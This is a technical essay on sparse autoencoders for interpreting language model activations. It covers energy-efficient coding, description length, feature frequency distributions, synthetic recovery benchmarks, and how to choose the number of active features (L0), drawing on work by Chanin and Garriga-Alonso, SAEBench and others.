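Levy and Baxter (1996) derived a firing rate. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, they argue that the choice of code should account for the energy a neuron needs to recover from an impulse, relative to the energy it uses while silent. The code with the greatest capacity is then generally not the best one.

Take an on/off unit that costs 1 when silent and $r$ when active, and let it fire with probability $p$. Its information per unit of energy is

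$$\frac{H(p)}{1-p+rp}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(1-p+rp)\log\frac{1-p}{p} = (r-1)H(p).$$

Most terms cancel when we expand both sides, leaving $\log p = r\log(1-p)$, or

$$p = (1-p)^r.$$

In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry extend this result to any number of states. In the most efficient code, a state that requires energy $E_j$ occurs with probability $e^{-\beta E_j}$, where $\beta$ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the silent state requires 1 unit of energy and the active state requires $r$, the active state's probability is the silent state's raised to the power $r$, as above.

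| Cost of firing relative to silence, $r$ | Best firing probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% |

Physiologists can estimate how much energy neurons use. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2017), in *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities*, estimate that the energy a neuron uses at rest in a 20-millisecond window is 0.005 to 0.1 times the extra energy it uses to spike. That corresponds to an $r$ between 11 and 201, and to best firing rates of about 1 to 8 spikes per second.

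The formula assumes independent, noiseless units. *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* points out that realistic noise makes the problem much harder to solve by formula. SAE features have no random firing, so they fit the noiseless assumption better than neurons do. Maximizing information per unit of energy may also be the wrong goal for some tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that it is right for an animal exploring at leisure, but that a cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information at a certain rate and should minimize the energy used to get it.

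An SAE feature uses no extra energy when it fires, so there is no energy ratio $r$ to put into the equation, but we can work backwards from a firing frequency to the $r$ that would make it efficient. In a dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64, the average frequency is 0.39%, which would be efficient if firing used about 1,400 times as much energy as silence. Doubling the dictionary at the same L0 raises the implied ratio to about 3,200. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 features and an L0 of about 50, it is about 97,000. These ratios reflect the dictionary sizes and penalties that researchers chose, so they aren't evidence about the language model.

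### Description length as a substitute cost

Bits are a more natural measure of a dictionary's efficiency. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the dictionary, and the sender wants to transmit an activation. The message must identify the active features, give their strengths, and correct the remaining error. By the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest total message.

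In the best code for an on/off feature, reporting a firing takes $-\log_2 p$ bits and reporting silence takes $-\log_2(1-p)$. A firing therefore adds

$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

bits to the message. That is 3.2 bits for a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, 8 bits at 0.39%, and 16.6 bits at 0.001%. L0 counts all three firings equally, but under description length a rare feature has to remove more error to earn its place.

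Putting these message lengths into Levy and Baxter's equation gives a circular result, because the ratio of the two lengths, $r = \log p/\log(1-p)$, satisfies $p=(1-p)^r$ for every $p$. At 0.39%, a firing takes 8 bits and a silence 0.0056 bits, which gives the same ratio of 1,400 as before. We therefore can't use description length to work out how often one feature should fire, only to compare whole dictionaries, including the error they leave.

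For example, assume that the error in a 768-dimensional activation is Gaussian and equally large in every dimension. Halving the squared error then saves 384 bits per token. With 16,384 features, a simple code uses 14 bits to name each active feature and perhaps 8 to record its strength, so 32 more active features add 704 bits. They lower the total number of bits only if they reduce the squared error to 28% of its previous value or less. With 4 bits for each strength, the limit is 35%, so the result still depends on how precisely the strengths are recorded.

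Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed this approach in 2024 under the name MDL-SAEs. They argued that rewarding only sparsity and reconstruction produces extremely wide, sparse dictionaries. Minimizing description length discourages this because each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit to the code that identifies each active feature. On images of handwritten digits, their method favored features for line segments over features for memorized whole digits or tiny fragments.

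### Equal use or a power law

If every firing is penalized equally, all features should fire equally often, because this maximizes the information the on/off pattern can carry for a given mean L0. The even dictionary from the previous section can carry 604 bits per token. The uneven dictionary, with 60 features that fire on half of all tokens and 6,384 dead features, can carry at most about 390 bits.

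A feature for Arabic script can't fire more often than Arabic appears in the text. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. If concept frequencies are similarly uneven, a dictionary could make its features fire equally often only by splitting common concepts or merging rare ones.

Learned features do fire at very uneven frequencies. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 features and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. Over that range, frequency dropped by a factor of about 30 in the smaller SAE and 14 in the larger one, compared with a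 factor of 100 under Zipf's law.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that features' document frequencies were approximately Zipfian in 32,768-feature SAEs trained on search models. They treated the features as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rarer terms. That weight is close to $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the share of documents containing the term, so it has the same form as the description length that a firing adds. If all features had the same document frequency, BM25 would weight them equally. The method beat the usual scoring of both single-vector search models they tested, which suggests that the features' document frequencies are informative. The Zipfian result doesn't establish the same pattern for token frequencies.

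### How a dictionary divides its capacity

Michaud and colleagues also model which concepts a dictionary learns. They assume that activations are sums of true features in perpendicular subspaces and that each learned feature serves only one of them. If true feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and the dictionary assigns $n_i$ learned features to it, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

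where $N$ is the size of the dictionary and $L_i$ is the loss on inputs that contain true feature $i$.

In the simplest case, a true feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, and one learned feature can represent it. The best dictionary of $N$ features then contains the $N$ most common true features. A larger dictionary adds rarer ones, which would explain why most firing frequencies fall as dictionaries grow.

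The outcome changes if a true feature is a manifold, such as a circle of directions, instead of a single direction. When Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs kept reducing their loss by using dozens of features, each covering a short arc. A large dictionary might therefore use features to divide common manifolds more finely instead of learning rare concepts.

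To see when this happens, they assume power laws for both frequency and loss:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}.$$

The best allocation is then $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of true features discovered grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would yield only five times as many true features. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so much capacity that a dictionary of 100 million features yielded only 3 million true ones.

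This allocation can also make firing frequencies nearly equal. With $\beta$ = 0.05, a manifold that occurs 100 times as often as another gets about 80 times as many features. If the features on each manifold share its occurrences equally, each feature on the common manifold fires only about 1.2 times as often as each feature on the rare one. Equal firing frequencies could therefore be a sign of wasted capacity.

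It is unclear whether real SAEs waste capacity this way. Michaud and colleagues take the Gemma Scope slopes to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but that doesn't follow from their formula. A slope of −0.74 means that $1+\alpha$ is 0.74, so $\alpha$ is −0.26, and the other slope gives −0.43. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than either value, so taken at face value the slopes suggest that discovery keeps pace with dictionary size. But the slopes describe the features the SAE learned, which may differ from the underlying ones. If 100 learned features each covered an equal, separate part of a manifold that occurs on 10% of tokens, the ranking would show 100 features at 0.1% instead of one at 10%.

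Their stronger evidence against waste comes from the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 features. But when the true feature's strength also varied, as it probably does in language models, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension.

### Synthetic tests with unequal frequencies

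In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether SAEs can learn true features of very different frequencies. They generated 768-dimensional activations from between 3,072 and 12,288 true features, with an average of 60 active on each sample. The probability that a true feature was active fell as a power of its rank, with an exponent of 0 (all features equally common), 0.5, 0.7 or 1. The Gemma Scope slopes fall within this range.

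Six existing types of SAE generally recovered the true features well when the dictionary was small and the frequencies fairly even. Recovery fell sharply as either condition changed. But uneven frequencies can't be the only problem, because large dictionaries failed even when all true features were equally common. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true directions and their matches in the learned dictionary, where 1 is perfect:

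| True features, all equally common | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Each sample has 60 active true features, so each feature is present in 1.95% of samples in the smallest setting and 0.49% in the largest. In the larger settings, features are rarer and their directions are more crowded, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

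Choi and colleagues trace part of the failure to the encoder. They kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and optimized the code for each sample separately. This raised the correlation between true and recovered activations from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE in the smallest setting. For TopK in the largest setting, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary had the wrong directions, which better codes can't correct.

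Their alternative, ConSDL, returns to Olshausen and Field's approach of optimizing each sample's code throughout training. It then refits the strengths of the active features without the L1 penalty, which otherwise shrinks them. It also discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions. ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and exponent, so a power law does not by itself prevent sparse coding from working, at least up to an exponent of 1.

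The benefit on real models was narrower. Across two language models and two vision models, ConSDL's dictionaries were more consistent across training runs than those of the other methods. In the synthetic tests, greater consistency was associated with better recovery. But when the researchers classified text using the five most informative features from Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.78 and the best SAEs scored 0.80. ConSDL also trains more slowly because it has to optimize each code separately.

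### Dependence between tokens

Choi and colleagues drew the true features for each sample independently, but consecutive tokens in a text share a subject, a language and often a sentence. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs ignore this. The sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens, so the corresponding prior is a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

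Under this prior, the codes of different tokens are independent and L0 has the same distribution at every position in the text.

Activations from two language models contradicted both assumptions. The number of dimensions the activations occupied grew steadily with position in the text, while it stayed nearly constant in artificial data with stable statistics. The correlation between tokens also changed with position. Projecting an activation onto those of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Any 500 vectors would explain some of the variance, because they can span many directions, so the paper also plots a baseline.

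The evidence shows that the prior is wrong, but it doesn't force the codes to be independent. The objective just has no term that uses the connection between tokens. A feature for Arabic can still fire on every token of an Arabic article, since the encoder responds to whatever each activation contains. L0 can also change with position, except in TopK SAEs. In the SAEs of He and colleagues, L0 was higher on longer documents.

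Lubana and colleagues also identify a problem with a tight L0 limit. If the activations near some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an SAE with low error must switch to different features between neighboring points. Similar activations then get different codes, which lose the local structure.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code represents what is left. This is close to Barlow's idea of saving nerve impulses for the unexpected. They acknowledge that the method still makes an assumption that may be untrue, namely that the leftover parts are independent over time.

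On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. Both had a normalized error of 0.139 on web text. The researchers then separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones and measured how similar the codes were to each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted part of the method's code scored 0.75 for slow changes, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. It also grouped tokens by event in 50 synthetic stories and correctly linked words in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb.

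L0 values from this method aren't comparable with those of an SAE, because the sparsity limit applies only to the part left over after prediction. L0 doesn't count the predicted part, which supplied 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even if activations are sums of a few true features, two different sets of features might produce the same activation. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give conditions that rule this out. They consider a network trained to predict labels, such as the next token, from data with hidden variables $z$. Under their assumptions, the part of the representation that affects the prediction is a linear function $Az$ when training reaches its optimum. The hidden variables can then be recovered if three conditions hold:

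- At most $k$ hidden variables are active on any input.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on.
- The true mixing matrix, which compresses the hidden variables before they affect the labels, has a spark greater than $2k$. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent.

The limit is $2k$ because two codes with $k$ active variables each can differ in up to $2k$ places. If the two codes gave the same result, the columns for the places where they differ would be linearly dependent.

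In a space of 768 dimensions, any 769 columns are linearly dependent, so the theorem can guarantee a unique code only up to $k$ = 384. Randomly chosen directions reach that limit, which is well above an L0 of 64, but structured directions can have a much lower one. If the seven days of the week are seven directions in one plane, any three of them are dependent, and the theorem guarantees a unique code only for $k$ = 1. The pentagon of features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model has the same limit.

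The theorem limits $k$, the number of hidden variables active on an input, and this limit must hold for every input. It doesn't restrict how often each variable is active across inputs, so the variables can be equally common or their frequencies can follow a power law. Mean L0 is not enough to check the condition, because a few tokens with many active variables could violate it.

A unique code can also be hard to find. In Zhou and Klindt's synthetic tests, a sparse decoder trained on the true values of the hidden variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which, like an SAE, has no access to those values, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did worse as more became active.

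The theorem also covers only the representation from which the network linearly reads out its prediction. In a language model that is the final layer, but many SAEs are trained on earlier layers. More fundamentally, Zhou and Klindt note that real data may not come from a sparse set of hidden variables.

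## Setting the number of features that fire per input

To compare SAE designs, researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. Balagansky and colleagues, for example, trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 32, 64 and 128 active features per token, and found that a single SAE of their own design matched or beat them all on this plot. Because error generally falls as L0 rises, researchers can't use the plot to identify a best L0. Most treat the choice as a matter of whether they prefer fewer features to read or a closer reconstruction.

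Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, dispute both practices. They argue that an SAE has a correct L0 for its training data, and that below this value the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error has learned the wrong features.

### Synthetic data with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations by adding up true features whose directions are all perpendicular. Their smallest test has five true features in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four.

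A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started an SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of features that fire per input. Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, and the directions for the other four features each gained a component of A. If A instead tended to be absent when the others were present, each direction gained a negative component of A. Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so this could affect many features. The paper gives the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

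The main test has 50 true features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing frequencies that fall steadily from 34.5% to 5%. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although these frequencies add up to 9.9. The SAE learned the true features when its L0 was 11. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others. With an L0 of 5, it mixed every feature, and the most frequent ones were affected worst.

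The researchers also limited the correct dictionary to an average of five active features and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct dictionary had 4.88. A plot of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the same argument and concludes that only the true L0 is valid.

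When L0 is too high, the spare active features let several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, and nothing in the loss favors the correct one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a companion post, shows that a small excess can be enough to cause this, using an example with 20 true features and a true L0 of about 5. An L0 of 6 left some features slightly wrong, and an L0 of 8 left most of them completely wrong, though without the systematic mixing that appears at low L0.

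Starting too high is still safer than starting too low. In the test with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training, always ending at 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

### Why a tight limit rewards mixing

A case with two true features shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose both have a strength of 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE can activate only one feature per token.

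The correct dictionary reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone but misses feature 2 entirely when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. Replacing the direction for feature 1 with a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2 gives an error of 0.31 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur. The average falls to 0.15, even though the new direction represents neither feature.

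Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs with perpendicular true features. Suppose that on some tokens feature $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but fails to make the top $k$. Tilting the direction of $i$ toward $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the average error by about

$$-2\varepsilon\, P(A)\, \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that this happens and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two strengths. The tilt also adds a false trace of $j$ to tokens where $j$ is absent, but that cost grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the error, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

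The proof requires only that some tokens contain more than $k$ true features. So for plain TopK, setting $k$ to the true average is not enough, although this consequence isn't discussed in the paper. If the average is 11, many tokens will have 12 or more true features, and the same pressure toward mixing applies. BatchTopK, which most of the toy experiments used, largely avoids this because it limits the total number of active features across a batch rather than the number on each token.

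But the proof doesn't explain the negative components. Strengths are always positive, so the formula always favors a positive tilt and can't change sign, which is the cause the paper gives. A likelier cause is the decoder bias, which the proof leaves out. The bias adds an average amount of A to every reconstruction. When a feature that rarely occurs with A is active, that amount is too high, and a negative component of A corrects it.

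### Detecting mixed features in the decoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. An earlier version of their paper used a decoder projection score. To compute it, the experimenter projects training activations onto every decoder direction, sorts the projections from largest to smallest, and takes the $n$th largest per token:

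$$s_n = n\text{th largest of } \{d_1 \cdot x,\ \dots,\ d_m \cdot x\}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the unit-length direction of feature $j$, and $n$ is far above any plausible L0. A feature that far down the list should be unrelated to the token, so its projection should be close to zero. If the directions are mixed, they share components with many unrelated activations, and the projection is larger. For dictionaries of 32,768 features, an $n$ of about 16,000 worked best.

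The 2026 version replaces this with a simpler score, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

If two directions both contain a component of the same third feature, they are no longer perpendicular, and the score rises. In the test with 50 true features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

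The newer score needs no activations, but it detects heavy mixing much better than light mixing. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every direction also contained a component of 0.1 along one shared feature, the average would rise only to about 0.019, whereas a component of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.09.

Either score can guide a sweep over L0:

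1. Train SAEs that differ only in L0, and include values that seem too high.
2. Compute the score for each SAE and plot it against L0.
3. Find the elbow, the point below which the score rises steeply.
4. Choose an L0 at or slightly above the elbow, and compare the choice with results on labeled data if any exist.

Both scores use only decoder directions, but the encoder determines when a feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right direction while the matching encoder entry is almost never in the top $k$. The average cosine also includes dead features, whose directions affect no reconstruction, so a second average over live features only is useful.

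A sweep takes a lot of compute because every point on the plot is a separate SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid this by adjusting L0 during training. Every 100 steps, their program estimated how the score changed with L0 and moved L0 in the direction that lowered the score, with a slight bias toward smaller L0. This worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because there the score is nearly flat just above the elbow and responds slowly to changes in L0.

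### Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B using BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features. They checked the score with more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier must recognize a labeled concept from only a few SAE features.

In layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, the elbow was at an L0 of about 200, and probing scores peaked at about the same L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs whose L0 the researchers could look up had an L0 below 100. By this measure, many widely used dictionaries contain mixed features.

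The evidence against a very low L0 is much stronger than the evidence for an L0 of exactly 200. In Llama the score had a clear minimum, but in layer 5 of Gemma it stayed almost flat over a wide range above the elbow, and its minimum was in that range. The paper recommends the score mainly for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low. The score also agrees less well with probing at high L0. In the earlier version, the average cosine agreed better with probes that use one feature, while the projection score agreed better with probes that use 16.

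A value of 200 also can't be the language model's true L0 in any simple sense, because it may depend on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with too few features can't represent everything present on a token, however many it activates. The authors call the resulting mixing "feature hedging" and attribute it to two causes, a narrow dictionary and a low L0. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what L0 to aim for if a model has almost unlimited features of ever lower frequency. The reply was that the number of features present on one token could still be small, so width and L0 are separate choices. But a wider dictionary can represent rarer features, each of which adds a little to L0, so the best L0 probably rises with width.

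### Feature absorption

Sparsity pressure also causes a problem called feature absorption, which affects pairs of concepts where one implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with one feature for "short" and one for "starts with S" should activate both on that word. But if the direction for "short" also contains the direction for "starts with S", the dictionary can leave the "starts with S" feature inactive and produce the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature.

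An L1 penalty directly rewards absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees a place in the top $k$ for another feature, which can reduce the error. In either case, a "starts with S" feature develops exceptions. It might fire on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason, so its firing frequency understates how common the concept is.

*A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured feature absorption using tokens' first letters, because the correct answer is known for every token. The study covered many SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels, and concluded that changing either is not enough to solve the problem.

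This limits what we can conclude about a correct L0 from the toy experiments. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* varies the strength of each feature from sample to sample to prevent absorption, so its perfect recovery at the true L0 comes from data in which one of the main known failures is unlikely.

### How benchmark scores change with L0

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on real models. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The results below are mainly for the largest SAEs, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

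| Measure | Test | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature and then predict which texts activate it? | Low |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature identify a labeled concept? | Often moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does switching off features for gender make a biased classifier better at recognizing professions? | Moderate, usually 20 to 200 |
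| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well from the reconstruction? | High |
| Absorption | Do first-letter features fire on every word they should? | High |
| RAVEL | Can an edit make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its language is French? | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does switching off the features for one class leave other classes unaffected? | High, above 400 |

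No L0 is best on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. This is lower than the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for the same layer, partly because Karvonen and colleagues gave weight to automated interpretability, which favors low values, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso considered only mixing when they looked for an elbow.

Some of these measures are also weak guides for choosing L0. Sparse probing scores varied little across all designs, widths and L0 values, so it is hard to tell which L0 gives the highest score. This also weakens the probing evidence for an L0 of 200, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more tasks and more features per probe.

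In a March 2025 update to the post that introduced the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs trained on a language model with random weights. These SAEs generally scored much lower than SAEs trained on the real model, but they did about as well on targeted probe perturbation. The researchers warn against comparing this measure's values across models. Even so, the result makes the measure poor evidence for an L0 above 400. RAVEL is more convincing because it tests what the model writes after an edit.

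The update also shows how dead features can distort a comparison. ReLU SAEs at first appeared to have less absorption than newer designs, but they had the most after the researchers improved the training method. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead features. A specific feature that never fires can't absorb a general one, so any comparison of absorption across L0 values should also report how many features are dead.

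### What known answers add

*SynthSAEBench* fills the gap between small toy models and real language models. Its 16,384 true features overlap in direction, are correlated, and include the kind of hierarchies that cause absorption. Its SAEs had only 4,096 features because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small to hold every feature.

The researchers varied L0 from 15 to 45 and tested how well each learned feature detected the true feature it matched best. Precision is the share of a learned feature's firings on which the true feature is present. Recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the learned feature fires. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision fell.

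Both quantities are tied to firing frequency. The number of correct firings is precision times all firings, and also recall times all true occurrences, so

$$\frac{\text{firing frequency}}{\text{true frequency}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 fires only two thirds as often as it should. But a feature can fire as often as it should while half its firings are wrong, if it misses an equal number of true occurrences. Matching the true L0 therefore doesn't guarantee correct features.

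No SAE came close to perfect detection at any L0. The best design reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. For a further experiment, the researchers set L0 to 25 because it seemed to suit most designs, although the true L0 is 34. We would expect this gap if a dictionary with a quarter of the features can account for only part of the true L0.

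The benchmark results also confirm that better reconstruction can come with worse features. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, detected true features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction but were poor at detecting true features. When the researchers packed the true features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed even better while its features got worse. Stronger correlations between true features also improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection, as expected from the mixing argument.

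### Choosing L0 from the data

In 2022, before SAEs were common on language models, Lee Sharkey tested them on activations with known features and found a "Goldilocks zone", a range of L1 penalties that recovered those features accurately. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) recounts this result and proposes a way to choose the number of active features for each input without tuning $k$.

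Their method, top-AFA, relies on a property of perpendicular directions. If an activation $x$ is a sum of perpendicular features of unit length, its squared length equals the sum of the squared feature activations $z_i$:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2.$$

The SAE adds features, strongest first, until their combined strength roughly matches the length of the token's activation vector. If the features are equally strong, a token with a long activation vector therefore gets more of them than a token with a short one.

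The directions in a real dictionary can't all be perpendicular. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. If $m$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two, the bound limits the sum only when $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/(m-1)$, which is 0.00006 for 16,384 features. Lee and colleagues estimate that an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.29 is achievable in 2,304 dimensions, and find that trained SAEs often exceed this value.

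The approximation can still work without the guarantee. If the cosines between active features were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and in 2,304 dimensions the two sides would typically differ by about 3% or less. But features that fire together may point in similar directions, and then the errors would add up.

The rule also doesn't determine L0 from the data alone, because the result depends on how the SAE has divided the activation into features, which is what the experimenter was trying to get right. For example, an activation of length 80 needs 64 features of strength 10, but 256 features of strength 5. Lee and colleagues report reconstruction comparable to that of the best TopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the method's loss weight may affect L0, and that the method seems to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. They also rule out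 minimum description length (MDL) for choosing L0 at a fixed width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction.

### Training for several values at once

Instead of choosing one L0, Balagansky and colleagues train a single SAE for every value up to 128. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, reconstructs each activation from its strongest feature, then from its two strongest, and so on, and averages the errors:

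$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} \lVert x-\hat{x}_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses the $j$ strongest features. Computing only every eighth term worked just as well. A user can then choose any L0 up to 128 after training. Automated interpretability was almost the same at 128 active features as at 32, while ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32.

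The mixing argument is a reason for caution, because the first term rewards the best reconstruction from a single feature, the most extreme case of an L0 that is too low. If the best L0 for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B is about 200, all 128 terms use an L0 below it. Balagansky and colleagues tested reconstruction, interpretability and firing frequencies, but not whether the features were mixed.

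*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests that the weights matter. The researchers trained one SAE on data with a true L0 of about 5, using the sum of two errors, one with four active features and one with eight. With equal weights, some mixing remained. When they gave the eight-feature error 20 times the weight of the other, the SAE recovered every true feature. They explain this by saying that each term discourages the mistakes the other would encourage. HierarchicalTopK could apply the same idea by extending its range above the elbow and giving the higher values more weight, though this would need a test on data with known features.

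### The case for a low L0

A person can read a list of ten features but not a list of 200. A dictionary meant to explain a model to people fails if nobody can read its explanations, however accurate they are. Karvonen and colleagues write that researchers commonly use SAEs with a low L0 because more of their features make sense to people. Automated interpretability results also suggest that more features are interpretable at a low L0.

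Sorting the active features by strength only partly helps the reader. If their strengths follow an exponential distribution, the ten strongest account for about 45% of the total activation when L0 is 64, and about 20% when it is 200. At an L0 of 200, the reader would need to look at about 77 features to cover three quarters of the total activation.

However, a short list is useful only if its features match their labels. Below the elbow, a feature labeled "French poetry" may also contain pieces of many other concepts. This matters most when someone uses the feature to change the model's behavior, because strengthening it strengthens every concept mixed into it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason such interventions have often been disappointing.

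The interpretability scores may also be too high for SAEs with a low L0. The test uses texts that activate the feature and random texts that mostly don't. On synthetic data, a low L0 gives high precision and low recall, so a feature is usually right when it fires but misses many occurrences of its concept. Few of those missed occurrences will appear in a small random sample, especially if the concept is rare, so they hardly affect the score.

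The number of features used in training doesn't have to equal the number shown to a reader. A researcher could train near the elbow and display only the strongest features, along with the share of the activation they cover. A low L0 in training makes more sense if the aim is to suggest hypotheses that someone will check by other means, since a few precise examples may be enough.

### Different tokens and different features

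Even the best average L0 will be wrong for some tokens. An opening marker carries little information, while a name in the middle of a complicated sentence may involve many concepts. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can vary the number of active features per token. To avoid mixing, a plain TopK SAE would need a $k$ near the largest number of features on any token, which would activate many unnecessary features on simple tokens.

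The best L0 may also differ between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma. With an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, a sign of heavy mixing. They were much closer to zero with an L0 of 200. Most were closer still with an L0 of 750, but a separate group of projections was very large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too low for some features and too high for others. BatchTopK can't correct this because it applies the same threshold to every feature.

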